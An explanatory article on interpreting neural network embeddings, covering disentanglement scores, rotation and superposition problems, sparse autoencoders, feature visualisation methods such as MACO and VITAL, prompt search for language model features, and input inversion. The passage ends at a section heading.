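# Feature visualisation of neural network embeddings, and how to evaluate whether an embedding is interpretable

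## What an embedding is and why it is hard to read

A neural network computes with numbers, so it has to turn each photograph, song or word it handles into a list of numbers, called the input's *embedding*. The network, or part of a network, that produces the embedding is the *encoder*. Recommendation services and language software rely on embeddings because a well-trained encoder places inputs with similar content close together, even when their raw pixels or letters are very different. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) describes an engineer who has embedded songs for a recommendation service and wants to confirm that the nearest neighbours of "Stairway to Heaven" include "Whole Lotta Love" and exclude "Let It Go".

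The engineer can run that check without understanding any of the numbers in the list. Explaining why the two Led Zeppelin songs are close together is harder, because nobody assigned the individual numbers a meaning. Researchers have built tools for this that synthesise inputs, reconstruct inputs from their embeddings, draw maps of embeddings, or split embeddings into simpler parts. They have not agreed on how to measure whether these tools make an embedding interpretable.

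A colour photograph shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, three per pixel. In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) examine several encoders, including a ResNet50, a standard image network, trained on photographs without labels by a method called DINO. This encoder outputs 2048 numbers for any photograph. Word embeddings are often shorter, with a few hundred numbers per word. Their best-known property is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) count this among the evidence that networks represent properties as directions, though they also cite a dissenting paper.

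A *direction* here means a vector of length 1 in the embedding space. Subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman", scale the difference to length 1, and the result is a candidate gender direction. An input's *score* on a direction is the dot product of the direction with the input's embedding: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is *cosine similarity*, which is the same dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1:

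cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

### Latent spaces that come with a decoder

Some networks can produce images from their vectors, which gives researchers a way to inspect the vectors. A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder together with a *decoder*, a network that turns a vector back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises vectors that stray from a simple bell-shaped distribution. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator takes the decoder's place. The vectors from which such a model produces images form its *generative latent space*. A researcher can test what the third coordinate does by raising it slightly and generating a new image. If the chair in the image turns and nothing else changes, the third coordinate encodes rotation.

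Researchers call a latent space *disentangled* when each underlying factor of the data (size, colour, rotation) has a coordinate of its own. Scoring this requires the right answers, which researchers get by generating the images themselves. In dSprites, one of the data sets used by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, known settings such as a shape's size and position fully determine each image. One popular score, the mutual information gap, asks for each factor how much the best coordinate reveals about it and how much the runner-up reveals:

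gap for factor z = [I(best coordinate; z) − I(second-best coordinate; z)] / H(z)

H(z) is the total uncertainty about the factor, and I is the amount by which knowing the coordinate reduces it. Suppose the size of a shape carries 2 bits of uncertainty, the best coordinate removes 1.8 bits, and the next best removes 0.3. The gap is then (1.8 − 0.3) / 2 = 0.75. The score is the average gap over all factors, and a perfect score is 1.

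Disentanglement has proved difficult to obtain and to measure, even with a decoder and known true factors. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and found that random seeds and settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Models that were disentangled according to one score were not always disentangled according to another. Some scores also miss certain failures. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested artificial encoders whose quality was known in advance, and one widely used score was perfect for an encoder that had lost nine of ten factors.

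There is also a mathematical obstacle. Locatello and colleagues proved that for any model with independent latent factors, there are infinitely many others that mix all the factors together yet generate exactly the same distribution of images. Training on images alone therefore cannot distinguish these models without a further assumption about the model and the data. The theorem does not establish whether a good assumption exists in any given case.

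An encoder such as the DINO network has no decoder, because it is trained to give similar vectors to altered versions of one photograph rather than to reconstruct the photograph. Bordes and colleagues note that such methods offer no direct way to get from the vector back to an image, so they trained a separate decoder afterwards. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) points out that current disentanglement scores do not apply to natural photographs, which come without a list of true factors. It is also unclear what such a list should contain. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a dog's colour and breed, which go together in nature, so no encoder could separate them strictly. It proposes instead to train a small classifier to predict one factor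 from the embedding, alter a different factor in the input by a controlled transformation, and measure how much the prediction worsens. This method works on real data, but it covers only the factors that someone has thought to name and knows how to alter.

### Why a single coordinate need not mean anything

Reading an embedding one coordinate at a time, without a decoder, can fail because a rotation can change every coordinate while leaving the dot products between embeddings the same. For example, the embeddings a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) have length 1 and dot product 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees turns them into (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.141, 0.990). Their dot product is still 0.707 × (−0.141) + 0.707 × 0.990 = −0.1 + 0.7 = 0.6.

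The same holds in 2048 dimensions. A rotation preserves every length, angle and nearest-neighbour list, so a search engine would return identical results from rotated embeddings. If the encoder's training goal depends only on such comparisons, its value is the same however the axes are rotated. Further layers that use the embedding do not fix the axes either. Elhage and colleagues observe that applying any invertible matrix M to a word embedding, and M⁻¹ to the weights that follow, leaves the network's overall computation unchanged.

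M does not have to be a rotation. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, show that three standard methods for word embeddings (LSA, word2vec and GloVe) fix the word vectors only up to an arbitrary invertible transformation, because the training objective contains the word vectors only as a product with a second set of vectors for contexts. If we double the second coordinate of every word vector and halve it in every context vector, the objective is unchanged, but b becomes (0.6, 1.6) and its cosine similarity with a drops from 0.6 to 0.35. The similarities therefore depend partly on which solution the training run reached. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, derive a related result for regularised linear models and caution against using cosine similarity blindly.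 Carrington and colleagues show that extra constraints can make the solution unique, but they choose those constraints for mathematical convenience, which gives no reason to expect readable axes.

Coordinates therefore need not mean anything, but they still can, because several things in a real network can break the symmetry. One is the architecture. Many layers apply an activation function to each coordinate separately; the common ReLU, for instance, replaces negative values with zero. Rotating the vectors before such a step changes the output, so the axes of that layer are special, and features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis, and add that features often fail to line up with it anyway.

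A sparsity penalty, which increases the training loss for every nonzero value, has a similar effect. In the example above, the absolute values of (1, 0) sum to 1, while those of its rotated copy (0.707, 0.707) sum to 1.41. Penalising that sum therefore favours the original axes.

The optimiser matters too, which was more surprising. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the layers pass along a shared running vector whose coordinates should in theory be arbitrary, but in practice they are not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attributed this to Adam, a popular training algorithm that scales each parameter's update by a running record of that parameter's past gradients. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, illustrates this simply. If you rotate a network's parameter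 space, train the network, and undo the rotation, plain gradient descent produces the same model it would have produced without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, found that Adam makes two rotationally equivalent transformers diverge from the first training step.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides perhaps the most direct evidence. Its modified optimiser tracks Adam's gradient statistics in a rotated basis, and the unusually large values that otherwise build up in a few coordinates almost disappear. A coordinate with unusually large values need not have a meaning, so this result weakens the rotation argument but gives little reason to expect that an embedding can be read entry by entry.

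Meaningful directions may still exist at an angle to the axes. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for them in CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions in one shared space. They compared the embeddings with copies in which they had rotated each embedding independently at random, which destroys any preferred direction. Embeddings of photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, differed clearly from their rotated copies, but embeddings of pure noise images did not (p = 0.62 and 0.81 on the two test statistics). So CLIP embeddings of photographs favour certain directions, which a method can search for.

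One such method is independent component analysis, which looks for axes along which the values are statistically independent. *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) uses it to interpret cosine similarity as a sum over axes, where each term represents the meaning that two words share along that axis. This interpretation depends heavily on the choice of axes. In the worked example, the similarity of 0.6 splits into 0.6 and 0 on the original axes, and into −0.1 and 0.7 after the rotation.

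### More features than dimensions

Even a better set of axes may have too few directions. A space of 2048 dimensions has at most 2048 mutually perpendicular directions, and an encoder of photographs may well distinguish more properties than that. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions, along directions that are only nearly perpendicular. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension if any two may overlap by a small fixed amount.

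Elhage and colleagues produced the effect in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When most features were present in most inputs, the network represented the two most important ones on separate axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

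Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is 0.31. If two neighbouring features are both present at strength 1, the score on the first direction is 1.31 instead of 1. Such errors are tolerable as long as few features occur together.

How much information can be recovered from an embedding depends on the method used to read it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share a single number h. The first feature adds 1 to h and the second subtracts 1. Reading a positive h as the first feature and a negative h as the second fails only when both are present and cancel. If each feature occurs independently in 5 per cent of inputs, this rule recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance.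 A linear readout of h recovers at most 50 per cent, however rare the features are. Failure to find a property in an embedding with a linear test is therefore weak evidence that the property is missing.

Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from the rotation problem, which looks much the same. If two perpendicular features are rotated by 45 degrees, every coordinate responds to both, but rotating them back separates them completely. With superposition, such as five features in a plane, the features overlap under any rotation. Superposition can occur in embeddings as well as in layers with special axes. However, the clean demonstrations come from toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

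If the hypothesis is right, the sensible move is to look for a large set of directions of which each embedding uses only a few. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that learns such a set. In the notation of Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, it takes an embedding e with p entries and computes a code z with m entries, where m is usually much larger than p:

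z = σ(W_enc (e − b_pre) + b_enc)

It then rebuilds the embedding from the code:

ê = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are matrices that the SAE learns, the b terms are constant offsets, and σ is an activation function such as ReLU. Each column of W_dec is a direction in embedding space, and the columns together form the *dictionary*. A *sparse feature* is one entry of this dictionary: its direction, together with the value that z gives it on each input. In the classic version, training minimises a loss with two terms:

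loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises every active feature, and λ sets how strongly. For example, suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild it from the first two directions with a penalty of (0.6 + 0.8)λ = 1.4λ, or from the third alone with a smaller penalty of λ. Another version, the TopK SAE, keeps only the K largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero.

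The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not measure whether people can understand its features. Researchers have trained SAEs on image and text embeddings in the hope that economical features will also be understandable. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that a large dictionary, nearly perpendicular directions and a sparse code are at most necessary for understandable features and do not guarantee them.

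### Fidelity, predictive value and legibility

"Does this tool make the embedding readable?" runs together three questions with different tests. *Fidelity* concerns the match between a visualisation and the embedding it stands for. To check a synthesised image, one can feed it back through the encoder and compare the vectors. *Predictive value* concerns people: after seeing the visualisation, can someone say better than before how the network will respond to a new input? *Legibility* is a property of the embedding's own features, and asks whether a person can understand what the individual directions stand for. (Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a finer scale of six levels, from mere presence in the vector up to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to, and they stress that evidence for one level does not automatically carry over to another.)

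Suppose an encoder records the animal in a photograph but not the background. Given the embedding of a spaniel, a decoder generates an image of a spaniel on a beach. Encoding that image gives almost exactly the original vector, so its fidelity is excellent. But a person who studies the image will wrongly expect the embedding to change if the spaniel is moved to a forest. Bordes and colleagues address this by generating many images from one embedding, which contains only what stays the same across them. This corrects the prediction about the background but doesn't make any of the 2048 coordinates easier to interpret.

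SpLiCE, a method for CLIP, rewrites an embedding as a short list of ordinary words. Anyone can read the list, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it loses a substantial part of the embedding's information. Singular value decomposition, an older technique that finds the main axes of variation in a set of vectors, keeps nearly all the information but often yields directions that nobody can name.

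## Synthesising an input that activates a chosen direction

A researcher who has found a direction in an embedding space, for example with a sparse autoencoder, still has to work out what it represents. One way is to collect its *exemplars*, the real photographs that score highest on it. Another is to construct an image that scores highly, which is called *feature visualisation* or *activation maximisation*. This doesn't require a decoder, but the encoder must be differentiable so that the researcher can compute how the score would change if any given pixel became slightly brighter.

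The procedure is a loop:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pass the image through the encoder, whose weights stay frozen, and compute the score on the chosen direction.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the image. This gives one number per pixel value, positive where a higher value would raise the score.
4. Move every pixel value a small step along the gradient.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

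*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), the best-known account of the technique, used 2,560 rounds per image. It argues that optimisation can separate what causes a response from what accompanies it. If most photographs of beaks also contain grass, the exemplars of a beak direction will contain grass too, but an optimiser should add grass only if grass raises the score.

### The objective

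Written as a formula, the loop searches for

x* = the image x that maximises S(x) − λ R(x)

S is the score, R is a penalty on unrealistic images (a *regulariser*), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If f(x) is the embedding of image x, the usual choices of S are:

- for a single unit or coordinate i: S(x) = fᵢ(x)
- for a direction d, by dot product: S(x) = d · f(x)
- for a direction d, by cosine similarity: S(x) = cos(d, f(x))

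The dot product and cosine similarity can rank images differently. If d is (1, 0), an image with embedding (3, 4) has a higher dot product with d than an image with embedding (2, 0), 3 compared with 2, even though the first embedding's larger component is orthogonal to d. The second image has the higher cosine similarity, 1 compared with 0.6. Maximising the dot product therefore allows unrelated content as long as the score rises, while maximising cosine similarity penalises that content.

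A sparse feature also requires a choice between two SAE vectors: the row of W_enc that detects the feature and the column of W_dec that writes it back into the embedding. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) maximises the activation that the encoder computes. In one example, from a network that represents each photograph by 512 numbers, the noise turns into circular shapes and then into recognisable golf balls. Other work targets the decoder column. The two vectors need not be parallel, so the two choices can produce different pictures of the same feature even when all other settings match.

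### Why the plain method produces noise

Olah and colleagues trace the technique to Erhan, Bengio, Courville and Vincent in 2009, who used almost no regularisation. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to convolutional image classifiers in 2013. Much of the research since then has dealt with the problem that, without a regulariser, optimisation usually produces an image of fine-grained noise that activates the chosen direction very strongly but has no recognisable content.

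These patterns arise partly because many tiny changes can together raise the score more than a single visible object can, and nothing in S favours the object. If the optimiser moves each of an image's about 150,000 values by only 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by roughly 1,500 times the average slope. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misjudges them.

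Network architecture also seems to contribute, though they say they do not fully understand how. Consider a layer that combines three neighbouring pixels into one number, then moves two pixels to the right and repeats. Every second pixel falls into two of these windows, and the pixels in between fall into one. The gradient is therefore systematically stronger at every second pixel, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the image.

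### Penalties, shifts, waves and learned priors

The most direct remedy is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The standard penalty is *total variation*, which Flovik writes as

TV(x) = Σ √[(x(i+1, j) − x(i, j))² + (x(i, j+1) − x(i, j))²]

summed over all pixels and colour channels. For a single row of pixels this reduces to the sum of the absolute differences. The flickering row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 costs 5, and the row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, which contains one clean edge, costs 1. A blank row costs nothing, so the penalty also discourages genuine edges. Blurring the image after every step has much the same effect and the same drawback.

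A second remedy is to shift, rotate, rescale or crop the image at random before each pass through the encoder. The effect of this kind of noise depends on its exact alignment. If the network responds to 0, 1, 0, 1 at one position, a one-pixel shift changes the pattern to 1, 0, 1, 0, and the response can disappear. A dog's face still activates the network after a one-pixel shift, so over many random shifts, adding the face increases the activation more than adding noise does. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

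Their main technical contribution was to stop adjusting pixels directly. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine grain, and the Fourier transform F converts an image into the strengths and positions of these waves. They optimised a list z of wave coefficients and recovered the image from it:

x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here w multiplies each coefficient by a fixed factor that is larger for broad waves than for fine ones, so each step changes large shapes more than fine detail. The change of variables does not affect which image is optimal, only the path the search takes towards it. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different solutions, but it reduced the noise even without any of the other remedies.

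The strongest remedy is a *learned prior*, which restricts the search to images that a generative model trained on photographs can produce. The results look the most realistic, but it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Olah and colleagues place all these remedies on a scale that runs from no regulariser, which produces adversarial patterns, to searching only real photographs, which brings in all their accidental correlations.

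Even a clean picture can be misleading, because it shows only one way to activate the target. One unit's picture looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but all had fur texture. The unit's exemplars were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars.

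They also visualised directions that combine several units. Adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often looked interpretable too, though less often than single units, which is a reason for caution when a direction's picture looks meaningful. They wrote that they "have almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt to solve this problem.

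### Fixing the strength of every wave

The 2017 recipe worked on networks of its time but poorly on larger ones. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the pictures had far more energy than photographs at high spatial frequencies, which carry fine detail. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

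Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests lie). Experiments in psychology suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase, because edges appear where the crests of many waves line up. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude r at its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ})

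The optimiser can no longer keep adding fine grain, because the total amount is fixed in advance. MACO needs no λ, has half as many numbers to optimise, and uses only two random alterations, cropping and added noise.

The pictures became more recognisable, at least by that paper's measures. Six other classifiers assigned 82 to 97 per cent of MACO's pictures for one network to the intended class, against 20 to 64 per cent for the 2017 method. With the random crops and added noise both switched off, the target unit's output rose from about 5 to 11.7, but the pictures moved much further from real photographs. The images that activate a unit most strongly are therefore not the most natural-looking ones, and any readable picture is a compromise between strong activation and realism.

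Fel and colleagues also measured predictive value. They showed 174 people recruited online pictures for a unit, then two copies of one photograph with a different part covered in each, and asked them to choose the copy that activated the unit more. People who saw MACO pictures chose correctly more often than people who saw pictures made with the 2017 method, who did not differ significantly from a control group that saw no pictures. All the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a named class, so the result may not carry over to an unnamed direction in an embedding. Fel and colleagues also caution that an accurate picture may have to look unnatural if the network relies on an unnatural cue.

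### Matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces maximisation with matching to about 50 reference images. These are random photographs of the class being visualised or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that activate it most. The optimiser adjusts a new image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references.

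To compare distributions, the method sorts them. Suppose one channel of a layer detects eyes and gives the values 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 at four positions of the generated image, so that there seem to be three eyes. In the reference image the values, from largest to smallest, are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The method assigns the largest reference value to the position with the largest generated value, the second largest to the second, and so on. The targets for the four positions are then 0.6, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the loss is the mean squared difference:

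(0.3² + 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.6²) / 4 ≈ 0.24

Most of this loss comes from the two surplus eyes, so the method suppresses the repeated motifs that spoil many earlier pictures. It does not constrain where in the image the one remaining eye appears.

Matching alone would also reproduce the background, because beak patches often contain grass. For units inside the network, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score. They compute this score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts at the target unit and divides its output, layer by layer, among the earlier activations that contributed to it. Grass that contributes nothing to the beak unit gets little weight. To visualise a direction rather than a unit, they start the calculation from the direction vector, at the position in the image that matches it best.

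Each picture synthesised for a ResNet50 class was fed back to the network to test fidelity, and CLIP was used to identify the class from the picture.

| Pictures | Correct class, ResNet50 | Correct class, CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| 2017 Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% |

DeepInversion, an older method for visualising classes, also uses feature statistics and optimises the network's class output directly. Its row shows that ResNet50 classified every picture correctly but CLIP fewer than a third, so high fidelity does not imply recognisability. MACO's low scores are hard to reconcile with the figures of Fel and colleagues. The two papers used different networks and settings, and *VITAL* reports in its supplement that raising the resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels cut MACO's score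 on ResNet50 from 29.4 to 2.1 per cent, so rankings of these methods evidently depend a good deal on such details.

VITAL's weakness is that it copies from its reference images. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 images from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, yet ResNet50 still classified 99.9 per cent of the pictures as intended. The references had changed the content of the pictures, and the fidelity check did not detect this. A VITAL picture is therefore partly a summary of its references, which reduces an advantage of optimisation, its independence from a data set.

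The same paper includes a study with 58 volunteers, in three parts:

- They rated how well pictures fitted a given word, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- They rated how well pictures of inner units matched the image patches that activate those units most.
- They described pictures in their own words, and a language model compared each description with the true class.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the first two, it received about ten times as many high ratings as its competitors, and in the third its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher. However, the second part favours VITAL because the method optimises its pictures to resemble patches of this kind. The other two parts measure whether people recognise a class, not whether they can predict how the network will respond to a new image.

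A smaller study with 42 participants came closer to testing prediction because it followed Fel and colleagues' protocol. For nine inner units, people chose correctly in 95 per cent of cases with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the 2017 method. The study did not test anyone without the pictures, so it is hard to say how much any of them helped.

### Two strawberry features

Most of this work concerns classifiers, whose output units correspond to named classes. The blog post *Playing with Vision Embeddings* (Jensen, 2026) applies the technique to DINOv3, an encoder trained without labels. It uses the small version of the model, which turns each image into 384 numbers. Jensen trained a sparse autoencoder on these embeddings with 12,288 features, at most 32 of which are active for any image. He then generated a picture for each feature by maximising the cosine similarity between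 the picture's embedding and the feature's decoder direction.

Jensen regularised the optimisation with the same kinds of crops and alterations used to train the encoder. DINOv3, like DINO, learned to give similar embeddings to altered versions of one photograph, so these alterations suppress noise and also suit the encoder. He also added a total variation penalty and generated the pixels with an untrained transformer, because the structure of such a network favours coherent images.

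The same pipeline can also take the whole embedding of a given photograph as its target, and Jensen used this to learn what kinds of images the pipeline tends to produce. Pictures generated from the embedding of an alpine landscape showed mountains, snow and a lake, but their colours were too strong, and objects were misplaced or duplicated.

He also added pairs of feature directions. Corn kernels plus a triumphal arch produced an arch made of corn, while corn kernels plus screws produced screws lying on corn. Adding directions therefore does not determine how their contents combine in the picture.

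Two features both produced strawberries. The picture for feature 1511 seemed to show one strawberry and the picture for feature 2314 a group. Jensen removed from each direction the part that it shares with the other:

d₁ − (d₁ · d₂) d₂

This made the contrast clearer, but feature 1511 could still stand for a single strawberry, a large one or a whole one, and feature 2314 could stand for many strawberries or for small ones. Feature visualisation is known to duplicate objects, so the pictures were especially weak evidence about number.

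Jensen therefore turned to controlled photographs. First he shrank a single strawberry. Feature 1511 weakened as the fruit got smaller, and feature 2314 strengthened until the fruit was about 30 pixels wide. Next he held the size at 125 pixels and added more strawberries, which raised 2314 and lowered 1511. Finally he compared one large whole strawberry with one large sliced strawberry:

| Photograph | Feature 1511 | Feature 2314 |
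|---|---|---|
| Whole strawberry | 0.511 | 0.218 |
| Sliced strawberry | 0.067 | 0.160 |

He concluded that 1511 stands for a single, large, whole strawberry and 2314 for many small ones, whole or sliced.

This informal post uses very few test images. The last comparison rests on two photographs that differ in colour and texture as well as in slicing, so "whole" might mean "red skin with seeds". The order of work is still instructive, because the pictures suggested a hypothesis that was then tested and narrowed down using inputs the optimiser had not made. Jensen points out that nobody could do this by hand for twelve thousand features.

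### Why text is harder

An image can change gradually because its pixels can become slightly brighter or darker. A text consists of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so it can change only by whole tokens, such as from "cat" to "dog". The gradient shows how to adjust the vector that represents a token, but the adjusted vector usually doesn't match any token in the vocabulary.

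Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured what happens without a regulariser. For each of 924 units in BERT, an early language model with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, they optimised a free vector and compared it with real words. The optimised vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each unit. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit", so the nearest word was almost useless for interpreting the vector.

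Baeumel and colleagues infer that single units do not encode words. They acknowledge that the optimised vectors may instead be noise, like the noise in images optimised without regularisation, which seems at least as plausible. The method did better on groups of units. For a given word, they took the 250 units it activated most, relative to each unit's maximum, and optimised one vector to activate them all. In 67 per cent of cases, the word nearest to that vector was the original word. Because they had chosen the units by their response to that word, this shows that the method can recover a word from a group of units known to respond to it, but it is weaker evidence about how BERT stores words.

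Later work stays within the vocabulary and searches for whole prompts. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) maximise

f(t) − λ × (average surprise per token)

where f(t) is the activation that prompt t produces and the surprise is the cross-entropy that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The second term penalises gibberish, much as total variation penalises noise. The search starts with random prompts of 12 tokens. For every position, the gradient gives a rough estimate of how the objective would change if another token stood there. The algorithm picks candidates from the 512 most promising tokens, runs the resulting prompts through the model to get their true values, and keeps the best. It does this for eight values of λ at once, so that the user can choose between a fluent prompt and a strongly activating one.

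For one unit of the language model Pythia-12B, the search found "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations such as "ie for example" also activated the unit strongly, though a search through ordinary text would rarely find them. Such a list supports only limited conclusions, because the unit responded mainly to example-related phrases only at activations above 5, and many unrelated prompts produced lower activations. The results also depended on the random starting point, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 starts.

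Single units are awkward targets if networks store features in superposition. *ContextBench* (Graham and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this kind of search, argues that sparse features give the search a more precise target. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested four search methods on 486 sparse features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The gradient estimate was noisy. The candidate tokens it ranked highest were hardly more likely than the rest to bring an improvement, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the largest improvements. Their method first grows several prompts from single tokens, using continuations to which the model assigns high probability, and then swaps tokens with the help of the gradient. It found a stronger prompt than the algorithm of Thompson and colleagues for 79 per cent of the features.

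Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5. Among prompts found by gradient search without a fluency penalty, those that activated the feature more strongly were easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). Adding a fluency penalty made no significant difference. With images, by contrast, the strongest activations come from noise. A likely reason for the difference is that a prompt search can only use tokens from the vocabulary, so even gibberish consists of readable pieces.

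However, the raters had already seen an explanation of each feature and its exemplars, so their ratings show whether a prompt fits a known explanation. A researcher with a new direction has no explanation to compare the prompt with. Cardoso and colleagues also measured each feature at the last token of a prompt, whereas a document embedding summarises the whole text. The search would still work for document embeddings, since it needs only a differentiable score, but a ten-token prompt may be too short to activate a direction that represents a document's topic or style.

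## Reconstructing inputs from a whole embedding

Feature visualisation examines one direction at a time, but a search engine or a classifier uses the whole vector. *Inversion* starts from a whole embedding e and finds or generates an input x whose embedding f(x) is close to e. If e came from a photograph of a spaniel, the reconstruction may show which properties of the photograph the embedding retains.

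The main difficulty is that many inputs share nearly the same embedding. The DINO ResNet50, for example, reduces 150,528 pixel values to 2048 numbers. For very small changes to an image, it acts almost like a linear map, so at least 150,528 − 2048 = 148,480 independent directions of change leave the embedding almost unchanged. Larger, visible changes can also have little effect on the embedding if training has made the encoder insensitive to them. Inversion returns just one of these many images. If a reconstructed spaniel wears a blue collar, the embedding may encode the collar, or the method may have returned an image that happens to include one.

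### Searching, decoding and sampling

A toy encoder shows how the main methods differ. It takes a two-pixel image and outputs the average brightness of the two pixels. Suppose half of all photographs are (0, 1) and the other half are (1, 0), so every photograph has the embedding 0.5.

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted image representations by optimisation, using the same kind of loop as feature visualisation. Such a search looks for

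x̂ = the image x that minimises d(f(x), e) + λ R(x)

where d is a distance between embeddings and R is a regulariser. With the two-pixel encoder and no regulariser, a search that starts from (0, 0) brightens both pixels equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). A search that starts from (0.8, 0) stops at (0.9, 0.1). Both results match the embedding exactly, and neither looks like a photograph. Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, makes the general point that the starting image, the regulariser and the path of the search determine which of the matching inputs comes out.

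A decoder replaces the search with a network trained on many pairs of embeddings and photographs. If its training penalises squared error, its best output for the embedding 0.5 is the average of the two photographs, (0.5, 0.5), which is a grey blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) trained their decoder as part of a generative adversarial network, which favours realistic output. A decoder of that kind might output (0, 1), but Bordes and colleagues point out that it is deterministic and so produces only one image per embedding. That image would not show that (1, 0) fits equally well.

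A sampling decoder also takes random noise as input, and ideally it would return (0, 1) half the time and (1, 0) the other half. The bright pixel would vary between samples while the average brightness stayed the same, which would show that the embedding records only the average.

A single reconstruction from a real encoder is as ambiguous as one from the toy encoder. In *Hypersolid*, Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026) train image encoders without labels, using a method that pushes two embeddings apart only when they are very close. They inverted their encoder and a DINO encoder by gradient search. The DINO reconstructions contained repeated cats and a boat in the sky. The Hypersolid reconstruction of a boat had a red funnel, which many boats have but the original lacked. They suggest that their encoder may give many related images very similar embeddings, but note that they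 looked at only a few samples. The search itself could also have produced the funnel. Comparing the embeddings of one boat photograph with and without a red funnel would help decide between these explanations.

### Many images from one embedding

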